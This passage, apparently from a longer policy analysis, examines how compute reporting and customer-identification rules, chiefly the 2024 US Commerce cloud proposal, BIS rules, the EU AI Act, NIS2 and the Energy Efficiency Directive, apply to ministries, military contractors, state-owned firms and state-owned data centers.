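# Military-civil fusion and the treatment of state customers in compute reporting rules

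## Compute reporting rules and the ways a state can be a customer

Compute reporting rules require companies that rent out large computers to identify their customers and report large AI training runs to a government. Compute means the processing capacity used to train or run AI models, or the amount of calculation that capacity delivers. A training run is one continuous process in which a model learns from data. Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

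Lawmakers count operations because the count gives a rough early warning. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that new capabilities and their risks are likely to appear first in models that took a great deal of compute, and that hardware is easier to detect and measure than the other ingredients of AI.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the European threshold as in force and the American one as revoked. Neither counts inference, the running of a finished model, so an army that runs someone else's model crosses neither threshold, however much it uses the model. Developers can also substitute inference for training. According to *Beyond Training*, a capability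 that takes 10^26 training operations in one design may take only 10^24 in a design that computes longer over each answer.

### Renting computers and identifying the renter

Few organizations that train large models own all the machines they use, and many rent them through infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The provider supplies processing, storage or networks, and the customer runs its own software on them. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule for American cloud companies, states that the customer typically controls the operating system and applications while the provider controls the hardware. The definition covers part of a shared machine as well as a whole "bare-metal" server. Paying for answers from a ready-made chatbot is a different product, because the customer cannot load and train a model of its own choosing.

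A compute provider is any company or body that gives others access to large computers, either directly or through a reseller that buys capacity and sells it on. Resellers matter to people drafting reporting rules because the company that owns the machines may know only the reseller's name, and there may be two contracts between that company and the user.

Under a customer identification program, a provider follows a written procedure for finding out and checking who its customers are. Banks have done this for decades under the label "know your customer". The Commerce proposal would have had providers collect, at the least:

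- the customer's name and address
- the means and source of payment
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which the customer uses the account

Providers would also have looked for beneficial owners, the individuals who ultimately own or control a customer. Commerce counted anyone with substantial control or at least a quarter of the ownership interests.

Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of the routine information used in such a check. They suggest that the few customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model should face the more thorough checks that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners.

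A provider's duty to identify its customers is separate from any duty to report them. When a provider identifies a customer, it keeps a record that the government can see if it has grounds to ask. A reporting duty requires the provider to send information to the government without being asked when a specified event occurs. In the rules discussed here, that event is a training run above a certain size or a contract that could lead to one.

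### What the owner of the machines can see

A large training run is hard to conceal from whoever owns the chips. The plainest evidence is billing information, since a provider has to know how many chips of each type a customer rents, and for how long, to charge for them. Multiplying the chips' combined speed by the rental time gives an upper limit on the operations the customer can have performed. Heim and colleagues judge this billing information very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter.

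The provider also measures electricity use and network traffic to maintain its equipment, and these readings help distinguish training from other work. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate and exchanging data with each other in recognizable patterns, with little traffic to the internet. The six commercial providers they interviewed said they often already collect such readings to tune their services.

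In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, software classifiers trained on more than 3,000 computing jobs told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. They are right to be cautious about this figure, because researchers had generated most of the labelled jobs themselves, under more controlled conditions than those in a commercial data center, and no customers were trying to evade detection. An error rate of 5% is also high when each error may get an innocent customer reported to a regulator.

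A customer that wants to hide a run can split it across several providers or accounts so that no single total crosses the reporting threshold. Heim and colleagues propose recording the rate of computing as well as the running total, since a customer with enough chips to quickly reach the threshold stands out even if it leaves before reaching it.

Compute providers do not normally see a customer's code or data. A provider can tell that a customer is training a very large model, and roughly how large, but not whether the model will translate novels or select military targets. Any rule that treats military computing differently therefore has to rely on something other than usage data to identify it.

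### How big is 10^26 operations?

The faster version of Nvidia's H100, a common data-center processor, has a rated peak of just under 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, without shortcuts that skip zeros. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so this example assumes that each sustains 40% of its peak, or about 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

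At 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. Running continuously, 10,000 chips would finish in about 6,900 hours, or roughly 290 days. They would reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations in about 29 days.

Both assumptions can change the answer substantially. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching the same threshold would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilization. That is about 130 million chip-hours, nearly double the figure in the example. Most of the gap comes from the peak speed, since their numbers imply about 6.3 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, well under the 10^15 in the example. The lower utilization explains only a small part.

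| Assumptions | Sustained operations per second, per chip | Chip-hours for 10^26 | Days on 10,000 chips | Chips for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak of 10^15, 40% utilization | 4.0 × 10^14 | 69 million | 290 | 32,000 |
| Peak of 10^15, 34% utilization | 3.4 × 10^14 | 82 million | 340 | 38,000 |
| Heim and colleagues | 2.1 × 10^14 | 130 million | 540 | 60,000 |

The spread hardly matters to a lawyer, because in every row the run occupies thousands of expensive chips for months, and the provider renting them out notices. But a factor of two matters a lot when estimating how many runs a given stock of chips could support, so it helps to state the assumptions alongside the estimate. Newer chips shorten the time in proportion to their speed.

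### Four ways a state can use compute

A state customer is a government body, armed force or intelligence service that rents compute, in its own name or through another party. States also train without renting anything. Four arrangements, lettered here because they serve as test cases throughout, cover most of the ground:

- **Case A.** A ministry or an armed force rents the chips in its own name.
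- **Case B.** A private contractor rents the chips and trains a model for the ministry.
- **Case C.** A state-owned company or a university rents the chips, and does military work on them among other work.
- **Case D.** The state trains on computers it owns, so there is no provider and no customer.

Cases A, B and D are all state-run training, meaning that a state body or its contractor carries out the training run on rented or state-owned computers. Case C is harder to classify because the same account may be used for a weapons project one month and a weather model the next. This case matters most for China, where the policy of military-civil fusion aims to join the civilian and defence economies so that each can use the other's technology, people and facilities.

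### The customer's duty and the owner's duty

Most of the rules described so far are customer duties, which are obligations on whoever rents out computers that begin when a customer signs up. The Commerce proposal defines a customer as any individual or entity that contracts with a provider to create or maintain an account.

A ministry that rents compute in its own name (case A) is easy for a regulator to identify because its name is on the contract. Heim and colleagues count government agencies among the customers of compute providers, and some providers hold classified government data. The difficulty is political, because lawmakers may decide to exempt these customers. They could do so through a status exemption, which depends on who the customer is (for example, any defence ministry), or a purpose exemption, which depends on what the computing is for (for example, national defence, whoever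 does the work).

In the contractor case (case B), a provider can follow every rule and still not detect the state's involvement. The firm gives its true name, the provider verifies its private shareholders, and the resulting report is accurate but mentions no ministry. Checking beneficial owners does not help, because the ministry is the firm's client and owns no part of it. To find the ministry, the provider has to ask on whose behalf the customer is training. The wording of the Department of Commerce's 2024 proposal suggests this approach, since the reporting duty covered transactions "by, for, or on behalf of" a foreign person.

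Ownership checks work better for the state-owned company (case C), because they identify the state as the owner. They may not identify any owner for a university, which can lack one in the ordinary sense. The checks don't separate military work from other work for either customer.

A rule can avoid having to separate state customers from private ones by covering companies according to where they are headquartered. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs US export controls, took this approach in a rule that came into force on November 19, 2026. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows they will go into a data center providing significant compute to or for certain companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It covers companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has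 its headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

This is an export control, but someone drafting a reporting rule could borrow its test. A provider can look up where a parent company is headquartered, and does not have to guess what a Chinese state-owned company does with its chips. But the test does not distinguish a Chinese games studio from a Chinese missile designer, and it does not identify an American or European company that trains models for its own defence ministry.

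When the state owns the machines (case D), a customer duty doesn't apply, because nobody opens an account that would trigger an identity check or a report. Only an owner's duty can cover this case. It falls on whoever possesses the computers or conducts the training run, whether or not there is a customer.

Researchers first raised the issue of internal compute use with private companies in mind. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, left open whether to extend the duty to large technology companies that use their own compute internally. A few months later, Heim and colleagues wrote more firmly that a company should not escape the duty by labelling its usage internal or declining to call itself a customer. The same issue arises when a defence ministry uses its own data center.

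In September 2024, BIS proposed a reporting duty for owners of compute (Federal Register, 2024). US persons would have had to notify the bureau every quarter if they were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. They would also have had to report acquiring or possessing a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second and internal networking faster than 300 gigabits a second.

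At 10^15 operations a second per chip, a cluster needs about 100,000 chips to meet the cluster trigger. The worked example has only 10,000 chips, but they perform 10^26 operations in under a year. A rule that counted only clusters would miss them, so an owner's reporting duty needs the trigger for training runs as well.

Copying the BIS text would still not settle case D. Its definition of a covered person includes individuals and entities organized under US law, "including organizations, companies, and corporations", but does not mention government agencies. BIS relied on a power to survey the industries that supply the national defence, and it expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. A drafter who wants an owner's duty to cover ministries or armed forces should name them.

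Even then, the report would rely on the state's word. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the European, American and British approaches it examined had set up an independent technical way to check that reported training compute is accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run. A provider that rents compute to a state can at least compare the state's declaration with its own usage and billing records, but when a state trains on its own machines, only the state has usage records.

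## What the 2024 US cloud rule would have asked of government and defence customers

The cloud rule that the Commerce Department proposed on January 29, 2024 has no clause specific to government or military customers, American or foreign, and no express exemption for them. Under its general definitions, the Pentagon would have been outside the rule, while the British and Chinese defence ministries would have been covered on nearly the same terms as each other.

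### Is a ministry a "person"?

The proposal classifies every customer as either a U.S. person or a foreign person. The regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), defines a U.S. person as a citizen or permanent resident, an entity organized under federal or state law, or any person located in the United States. Once a provider has established that a customer and all its beneficial owners are U.S. persons, the rule no longer applies to the account.

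The rule defines a person as an individual or entity, and an entity as a partnership, association, trust, joint venture, corporation, group, subgroup "or other organization". The list does not name governments, but a ministry is an organization in the ordinary sense, so the definition most naturally covers it. However, American courts generally presume that "person" in a statute excludes the sovereign, and a foreign ministry's lawyers could make the same argument about a regulation. If they won, the provider would not have to verify the ministry's identity or report on it to Commerce.

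The 2024 rule would probably have covered government customers, although its list of entities does not mention government bodies. The list includes groups, and the rule's definition of a foreign jurisdiction treats a government as a group by referring to a "person or group of persons" exercising sovereign authority. The address rules also allow for an entity that "is not a business". BSA, a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, told Commerce that it read the rule as covering providers' government customers (BSA 2024). Adding "government body" to the list would have made this explicit.

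The rule would not have required reports on an American agency, whether or not the agency counts as an entity. If the Pentagon is an entity, it is a U.S. person, and if it isn't, it cannot be a customer. The rule covered only foreign customers because Commerce was relying on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate certain foreign dealings during a declared emergency. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, argued that the Act gives no power over transactions without a foreign interest. A drafter who wants to cover the American government's own training runs therefore needs a different statute.

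Providers would still have had to check American agencies and contractors once, at sign-up, because the rule would have required reasonable diligence on anyone who claimed to be a U.S. person. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies and data centers, complained that a provider can only be confident a customer isn't foreign by checking every customer.

The rule's definition of malicious cyber-enabled activity comes close to a purpose exemption, because it excludes anything "authorized by or in accordance with U.S. law". An American military hacking operation is therefore not malicious under the rule, but the same operation by the French army might be, even if it is lawful in France. The exclusion does little to help an army avoid the report on large training runs. A model is reportable if its capabilities could be used for malicious activity, even if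 whoever trains it has a lawful purpose.

### Looking for the owner of a ministry

Identifying a customer's beneficial owners, meaning individuals who own at least a quarter of it or have "substantial control" over it, works well when the customer is a shell company with one rich person behind it.

A ministry has no shares, so nobody can qualify as its beneficial owner by owning a quarter of it. The remaining test is substantial control, a phrase that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not define and invited comments on. At a defence ministry, the obvious candidate is the minister. A provider that took the rule literally would have to ask for the minister's contact and payment details, and might have to do so again after an election, since customers must tell the provider when they add a beneficial owner. None of this would help Commerce, which already knows who runs a body such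 as the British defence ministry.

The test does more harm when the customer is a state-owned company. The share register shows that the state owns the firm, but a finance ministry that holds all the shares is not an individual, so nobody meets the ownership test. The provider then has to identify someone with substantial control, perhaps the chairman or the official who appoints the chairman. It could end up with the chairman's full contact details and no record that a government owns the company. It would be better to ask customers directly whether a state owns them.

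Suppose a Chinese state-owned company sets up a subsidiary in Delaware. The subsidiary is a U.S. person because it is organized under American law, but its account falls outside the rule only if its beneficial owners are all U.S. persons too. No individual owns a quarter of the subsidiary, so the result depends on whom the provider considers to be in control, and two careful providers could disagree. If the provider chooses the subsidiary's chief executive, who lives in California, the account falls outside the rule, because the definition of a U.S. person covers anyone located in the United States, regardless of nationality. If it chooses the parent's chairman in Beijing, the account stays covered.

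### Exemptions for good security

Section 7.306 of the proposal lets the Secretary of Commerce exempt a provider, a foreign reseller, or a "specific type of Account or lessee", but only after finding that the provider, reseller, account or lessee follows security practices that deter abuse. Being a government is not a ground for an exemption, so friendly ministries would have to meet the same test.

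To get an exemption, a provider would submit an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program, a written plan for spotting and handling warning signs such as suspicious identity documents or odd account activity. The Secretary of Commerce would consult the Secretary of Defense, the Attorney General and the heads of homeland security and intelligence, and would consider, among other factors, how far the provider cooperates with law enforcement. The Secretary could revoke the exemption at any time.

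Executive Order 13984, the presidential order behind this section, was looser on exemptions than the proposed rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the order, the standards for an exemption "may include" a finding about security practices. The proposal changed this to "will include". Commerce could probably have exempted allied defence ministries from identity checks without a new order.

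CCIA pointed out that the exemptions in section 7.306 do not cover the duty to report large training runs. Even a provider with an excellent security record would have had to report a qualifying run by the armed forces of a NATO member.

### The report on a large training run

Section 7.308 applies when a provider knows of a deal with or on behalf of a foreign person that produces or could produce a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. Knowledge includes having reason to believe that such a deal exists, and willfully avoiding the facts is evidence of knowledge.

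AGORA's copy of the text includes worked examples of reportable deals. In one, an American company invests in a foreign company and pays partly in cloud credits, with reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train such a model. In another, an American company agrees to train a model for a foreign client and learns partway through training that the model will meet the technical conditions. The deal becomes reportable at that point. The analysis would be the same in both cases if the foreign party were an air force.

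The proposal does not define how large a "large" model is. BIS planned to publish technical conditions later, possibly including a training compute threshold. The proposal's listed capabilities range from finding software vulnerabilities to spreading disinformation and selecting targets. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, judged that any model able to write computer code would count as potentially capable, which would include most recent language models. Until BIS set a size threshold, a provider could not have known which of an army's models to report.

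The provider has 15 calendar days to file, counted from the transaction or from learning of it. The report repeats the identity details from sign-up and adds facts about the run:

- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and completion dates
- training practices, including the model of chip
- policies for protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the finished model)
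- security breaches in the past four years that exposed model weights or source code, or did other major damage

BIS could then ask for more information on anything that raised national-security concerns, and the provider would have another 15 days to answer.

An allied army would find the last item on that list hard to accept, because it would have to tell an American company about four years of its own security failures, and the company would report them to the American government. BIS estimated that a provider would need twenty minutes, on average, to prepare a report. That is plausible if the provider only has to copy billing records, but not if it has to obtain a breach history from a foreign defence ministry.

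A provider knows only what a customer volunteers about its training and security practices, as SIIA (2024), another software trade association, told Commerce. If a ministry refused to share this information, the provider would have to turn away the business or risk a penalty. The maximum civil fine is $250,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A willful violation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

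The report can also omit the ministry behind a contractor. Training on behalf of a foreign person can trigger a report, but the report has to identify only the customer and the customer's beneficial owners. Payment details might reveal the ministry, and BIS could send a follow-up question, but it would need some reason to ask. Requiring the report to name the party the work is for would fix this.

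Foreign resellers would have had much the same duties, enforced by the American provider. Under the rule, a reseller must run its own customer identification program and report a qualifying run to the provider within 15 days. The provider must forward the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. If the reseller breaks the reporting rules and does not fix the violation, the provider must suspend its supply. If the provider knows that the reseller has not fixed defects in its customer checks, it must end the relationship within 30 days.

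If an allied country's state telecoms company resold American cloud capacity to that country's army, it would have to report the army's AI training runs to its American supplier, which would pass the reports to the US government. If the company refused, it would lose its supply. Few governments seem likely to allow such reporting.

### The four cases under the rule

In all four test cases, the state and its contractor belong to the same country and rent directly from a provider in the United States, and the model is large enough to report.

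| Case | United States | Allied government | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Ministry or armed force rents in its own name | Outside | Identity check and training report | Same as an ally, unless Commerce restricts the account |
| B. Contractor rents for the ministry | Outside, if all its beneficial owners are U.S. persons | Identity check and training report, with no requirement to name the ministry | Same as an ally, unless Commerce restricts the account |
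| C. State-owned company or university rents | Outside | Identity check, perhaps with no 25% owner to name; training report whether the work is civilian or military | Same as an ally, though an American subsidiary may drop out |
| D. State trains on its own machines | Outside | Outside | Outside |

The rule could still partly apply to an American contractor in case B. If one of its founders lives in London and holds a 25% stake, the contractor has a foreign beneficial owner, and the cloud provider would have to verify that owner even though all the work is for the Pentagon. The provider would not have to file a training report as long as the transaction is not made by or for a foreign person.

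Section 7.307, on "special measures", was the rule's main tool for treating China differently from an ally. It would have let the Secretary prohibit or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person, or for foreign persons in a particular country, after finding that they were using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. One factor was whether the country had a mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States. A finding would have lasted at most a year unless the Secretary extended it, and providers would have had 180 days to comply. Commerce could have used this power to shut out Chinese military customers, but it had no equivalent power to exempt allied ones from the training report.

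The rule is harder to apply to contractors that work across borders. A wholly American-owned firm might rent chips from an American provider to train a model for the British defence ministry. Section 7.308 covers the deal, because the firm is training on behalf of a foreign person. But section 7.302 exempts an account from all the other rules in the same subpart, including section 7.308, once the provider has confirmed that the customer and its owners are American. It is unclear from the text which section prevails. Given the purpose of the reporting requirement, section 7.308 should probably prevail, since otherwise any foreign military could avoid a report by hiring an American intermediary.

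A foreign state can also rent from a provider that the rule does not cover. The rule binds only U.S. persons that offer cloud services, and the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to clarify that an American provider's foreign subsidiary is not one of them. A ministry that signs with a European subsidiary is outside the rule if the subsidiary owns the servers and runs them in Europe. If the subsidiary resells its American parent's capacity, it would probably count as a foreign reseller, and the rule's duties would apply.

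### What commenters wanted for governments

The preamble to the proposal mentions governments as victims and investigators of cyberattacks but does not discuss government or military customers. BSA raised the subject in two sentences of a ten-page comment. It noted that the rule covered government customers and suggested exempting lower-risk governments as one way to narrow it. BSA did not list those governments or say whether their contractors would also be exempt.

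Other industry proposals would have applied the rule according to the customer's country. Voci (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, wanted identity checks only for customers from countries of concern or, failing that, an exemption for close security and trade partners, such as NATO members and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. He also wanted training reports to cover only customers based in countries of concern. In a joint letter that CCIA (2024) published, eleven trade associations asked Commerce to consider the same limit on training reports because they feared that a wider duty would undermine relations with allies. In arguing against the rule, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition quoted a presidential advisory committee's earlier warning that identity checks might increase friction with key allies.

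An exemption by country would answer the complaint about allied ministries, but it would also exempt every private company in those countries. Commerce would then learn nothing about a commercial lab in London training a model with the same hacking capabilities. A test based only on the customer's location would also be easy to satisfy through a foreign subsidiary, since a Chinese state firm's subsidiary in Singapore would count as Singaporean. The BIS remote-access rule described earlier avoids this problem because the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters also counts.

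Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the identity checks but advised BIS to delay the training reports until allies had adopted matching rules. They expected that allied developers would otherwise worry about American access to information on their models and move to providers outside American jurisdiction. BSA made a related proposal that developers report their compute to their home governments, which would then share the information. This is sensible for a private lab, but a defence ministry would be reporting to the government it belongs to, and other countries would learn only what that government chose to share.

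CCIA warned, out of concern for privacy, that foreign governments might copy the American rule. A copied rule could also affect military customers. If France adopted the text with the countries swapped, a French cloud company would have to report an American armed service's training run to the French government. The United States would presumably object. A drafter can quickly check any duty aimed at foreign ministries by asking whether their own government would object if another country imposed the same duty on it.

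Several commenters also pointed out that the Stored Communications Act restricts what cloud companies may tell a government body about their customers without a subpoena, court order or warrant, with narrow exceptions such as consent. To get around this, BSA suggested that foreign customers notify the American government themselves once they have access to enough compute, while the provider only checks that a notice exists. A ministry might prefer this to giving the information to a company, or it might refuse to file anything with a foreign regulator.

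BSA and the Chamber both wanted a definite threshold and suggested 10^26 operations. Voci would also have counted only the operations performed on export-controlled chips within a limited period, such as three months, to avoid catching customers who reach the total slowly through other work. But an army willing to wait could stay under the threshold by spreading a large run over a longer period. At the 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip assumed in the earlier worked example, 10,000 chips perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. They would complete a run of 10^26 in 290 days without crossing the threshold in any three-month period.

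The most common objection was that identity checks don't work on hostile states. Voci argued that government-backed hackers from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia already use stolen credentials to pass as Americans. This argument is strong for the small, short-lived servers that hackers rent to launch attacks, but much weaker for a training run that occupies thousands of chips for months, because a stolen password wouldn't get anyone that much hardware. A state that wanted to hide such a run would more likely use a real company as a front, and the beneficial-owner test would have to reveal the state behind it.

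Commenters also disputed BIS's estimate that identifying and verifying one customer and keeping the record would take twenty minutes. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a 2022 survey in which banks took between 31 and 210 days to complete a single review. Most cloud customers would surely take closer to the BIS estimate, but a foreign state-owned company with several layers of holding companies would take closer to the time banks reported.

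### The orders behind the proposal and its status

The proposal combines two presidential orders. President Trump's Executive Order 13984, signed on January 19, 2021, required Commerce to make cloud providers verify the identities of their foreign customers, and allowed for exemptions and special measures. It relies on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama declared in April 2015. Commerce requested comments in an advance notice in the Federal Register (2021) that September and received 21. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 added the training report and the identity checks by foreign resellers.

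Several trade associations asked Commerce to split the proposal in two, partly because officials and industry had spent far less time on the AI provisions. President Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, but left Order 13984 in place. When he renewed the cyber emergency for another year in March 2026, the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) listed Order 13984 among the steps taken under the emergency and noted that Order 14110 had been revoked.

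The identity checks therefore still have a presidential order behind them, but the order that called for the training report has been revoked. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Order 13984 deals with identity checks, record-keeping, exemptions and special measures, while the instruction to collect reports on training runs came from the revoked Order 14110. A government lawyer could argue that the training report never depended on Order 14110, because the bureau's proposal omits it from the list of legal authorities and cites Order 13984 and the emergency statutes, but the bureau's own account makes that argument look weak. A new order or a statute would be a safer basis for reviving the report.

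AGORA lists the whole proposal as not enacted, based on a copy collected in March 2025. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule or withdrawn the proposal since then, so its requirements are not in force.

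## The forms an exemption for government and defence can take

The 2024 cloud proposal has no express exemption for governments, so a drafter who wants one has to find wording elsewhere. Rules on banking, AI, energy and network security contain such exemptions. They may exempt a body because it is part of a government, work because it has a military purpose, or a site or supplier because it serves only the state. Several American laws have no exemption clause but use definitions that do not cover the state. Under China's laws, the military's own command is responsible for military matters.

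Few of these laws concern compute, but we can compare them by copying each clause into a hypothetical reporting rule with both a customer duty and an owner's duty, then applying that rule to the four test cases: a ministry that rents in its own name (A), a contractor that rents for a ministry (B), a state-owned company or university with mixed work (C), and a state that trains on its own machines (D).

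### Exempting a government body

A 2016 rule from the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network requires American banks to identify the beneficial owners of companies that open accounts. The rule exempts American federal, state and local agencies, as well as any foreign government department, agency or political subdivision that "engages only in governmental rather than commercial activities".

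This is a status exemption, and its effect for foreign governments is narrow. A bank that opens an account for the French defence ministry can skip the search for owners but must still record the ministry's name and address, because the separate customer identification rule exempts American agencies but not foreign ones. In a cloud rule, the same clause would end the pointless search for a ministry's owner while keeping the identity check and the training report.

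The bank decides whether a customer qualifies, largely from what the customer tells it, and a bank examiner can review the file later. Most ministries are easy to classify. But a defence ministry that licenses its satellite maps to shipping companies does some commercial business, so on a literal reading of the word "only" it loses the exemption for everything. A state-owned company (case C) also loses it on that reading, and a public university that sells research probably does too. A private contractor (case B) never qualifies because it is not a government department.

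A drafter could widen the clause to remove every duty. Cases A and D would then be exempt, while B and C would still be covered. A ministry could keep a run out of the register just by signing the rental contract itself.

### Exempting work with a military purpose

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers a private contractor as well as the army it works for.

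The clause has a gap that drafters should avoid copying. It refers to AI systems, meaning finished products, but does not mention general-purpose AI models. Those models have their own chapter in the Act, which includes the compute reporting requirement. Article 52 requires the provider of a model that reaches 10^25 operations to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will.

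An army that trains a model and keeps it to itself escapes this duty anyway, because a model's provider is whoever places it on the EU market. (The Act's definition of a provider expressly includes a "public authority, agency or other body"; the American texts lack such wording.) A contractor that sells a general-purpose model to a ministry is in a weaker position, because a sale is a commercial supply. It would have to rely on another sentence of Article 2(3), which preserves the member states' powers over national security whatever type of entity they entrust with the task. To cover such contractors clearly, an exemption from a duty on models should mention models.

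A developer decides for itself whether its work qualifies for the exclusion, and it does not need approval or have to tell the Commission. According to Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the Act covers a system that its developer markets for both military and civilian purposes. It also covers a purely military system once someone starts using it for civilian work or ordinary policing.

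That rule makes sense for finished products but works badly for training runs, because the same model can serve either purpose and the developer can change its mind. In the earlier example of a 290-day run, a civilian developer would have to notify the Commission by day 43. A contractor that planned a purely military model, finished it and then decided to sell a civilian version would have nothing to report until about eight months after day 43.

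A purpose exemption covers cases A, B and D if the work is purely military. A university in case C would leave out its weapons project and report its weather model. If it trained one model for both purposes, it would have to report that model too. The provider renting out the machines cannot check what the work is for.

The Council of Europe's AI convention, a human rights treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, treats defence and national security differently. Article 3(4) excludes defence entirely: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." Under Article 3(2), a state may apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests but "shall not be required" to, on the understanding that it respects international law and its own democratic institutions.

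The treaty has no compute reporting rule, but it shows what happens when each state judges its own exemption. States that join must report periodically to a conference of all members on how they apply the treaty to public authorities and private companies, but they don't have to report what they have exempted as defence or security work. A separate clause excludes most research and development on systems not yet available for use, which would cover most training runs, whoever conducts them.

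For the activities that remain, Article 3(1) covers public authorities "or private actors acting on their behalf", so the same rule applies to the contractor in case B and its ministry. A drafter could use this phrase to exempt both or to cover both.

### Exempting sites and suppliers that serve only the state

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive exempts some data centers as whole facilities. Article 12 requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to publish facts such as their floor area, installed power and energy use. The requirement does not apply to data centers "used for, or providing their services exclusively with the final aim of" defence and civil protection.

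The 500-kilowatt threshold is low for AI computing. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 500 kilowatts will run about 50 servers, or 400 chips. The 10,000 chips in the worked example would need about 12.5 megawatts, 25 times the threshold. Any site that could train a frontier model therefore falls under the reporting rule unless it is exempt.

An exemption for a building is easier to check than one for a purpose, because an inspector can look at the list of tenants, or at who signed the contracts, without learning anything about the work inside. The exemption is also limited in practice, because a commercial operator loses it by taking on one civilian customer, and few can afford to keep a large site for the military alone. However, the wording is careless enough that a lawyer could argue that "exclusively" limits only the second half of the phrase, so that a data center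 "used for" defence qualifies even if half its racks belong to civilian customers. Putting "exclusively" before both halves would fix this.

Under this form, a ministry or contractor that rents space in an ordinary commercial data center (cases A and B) gets no exemption, but one that rents a dedicated military site does. A university's shared machines (case C) remain covered by the reporting rules. The state's own defence data centers (case D) are exempt, but a weather service's supercomputer is exempt only if it serves defence and civil protection exclusively.

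NIS2, the EU's directive on network security, combines a status exemption with one for suppliers. It requires companies in important sectors, including cloud and data-center providers, to manage security risks and report serious incidents. Article 2(7) excludes public bodies that work in national security, public security, defence or law enforcement. Article 2(8) lets a member state exempt "specific entities" that do such work or "provide services exclusively to" those public bodies.

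The supplier's exemption depends on how much of its work is for defence or security. It lifts the risk-management and incident-reporting duties only for that work, so a company with other customers still has to report incidents that affect them. A member state can also exempt a company from the official registers, but only if all its work is for defence or security. A drafter could apply the same idea to compute. A cloud company would leave the army's run out of its reports but include everyone else's, and it could be left off the register only if it worked solely for the army.

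The government decides which suppliers are exempt, so a contractor cannot exempt itself by describing its work as defence. In case B, this is an improvement on a purpose exemption. But the government is usually also the exempt supplier's customer, and NIS2 does not require it to publish the list of exempt suppliers. Other countries could not check whether a government had exempted two specialist companies or most of its cloud industry.

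Article 2(11) of NIS2 is narrower than an exemption. The directive does not require anyone to supply information whose disclosure would harm a member state's essential interests in national security, public security or defence. A compute rule with this clause could still require notice of a run while letting the state withhold the run's location and purpose.

### Leaving the state out through definitions

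Most American rules on AI developers have no exemption for the federal government because their definitions do not clearly include it. For example, the definition of a "covered U.S. person" in the owner's reporting duty that BIS proposed in September 2024 includes any entity organized under American law and its foreign branches, but does not mention government agencies.

The underlying statute suggests that the Pentagon is not covered, though whether it is an "entity organized under American law" is open to argument. The Defense Production Act, from which BIS took its survey power, lists state and local governments and their agencies in its definition of a person, but not federal ones. A state university would have had to report a qualifying run. So would a contractor training a model for the Air Force, because BIS proposed no exception for defence work. The Air Force would probably not have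 had to report the run if it had trained the same model with its own staff.

The result is odd at sites where a company operates the government's computers. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, belongs to the Department of Energy, but a limited liability company runs it under contract. If that company conducted a training run above 10^26 operations on the laboratory's computers, it would fit the definition of a covered person, even though the state owns the computers and pays for the work. So if BIS meant to exclude case D, the definition excludes only part of it.

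The proposal, which came from Executive Order 14110, does not appear to have become a final rule. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how sharply the Trump administration has departed from that order's approach.

Two states have filled part of the gap. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, regulate developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Neither law requires developers to report each training run. The strictest requirements, including publishing a safety framework, apply to a "large frontier developer", which is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of federal and state texts, the revenue test appears only in the definition of large developers, so smaller developers still have some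 obligations.

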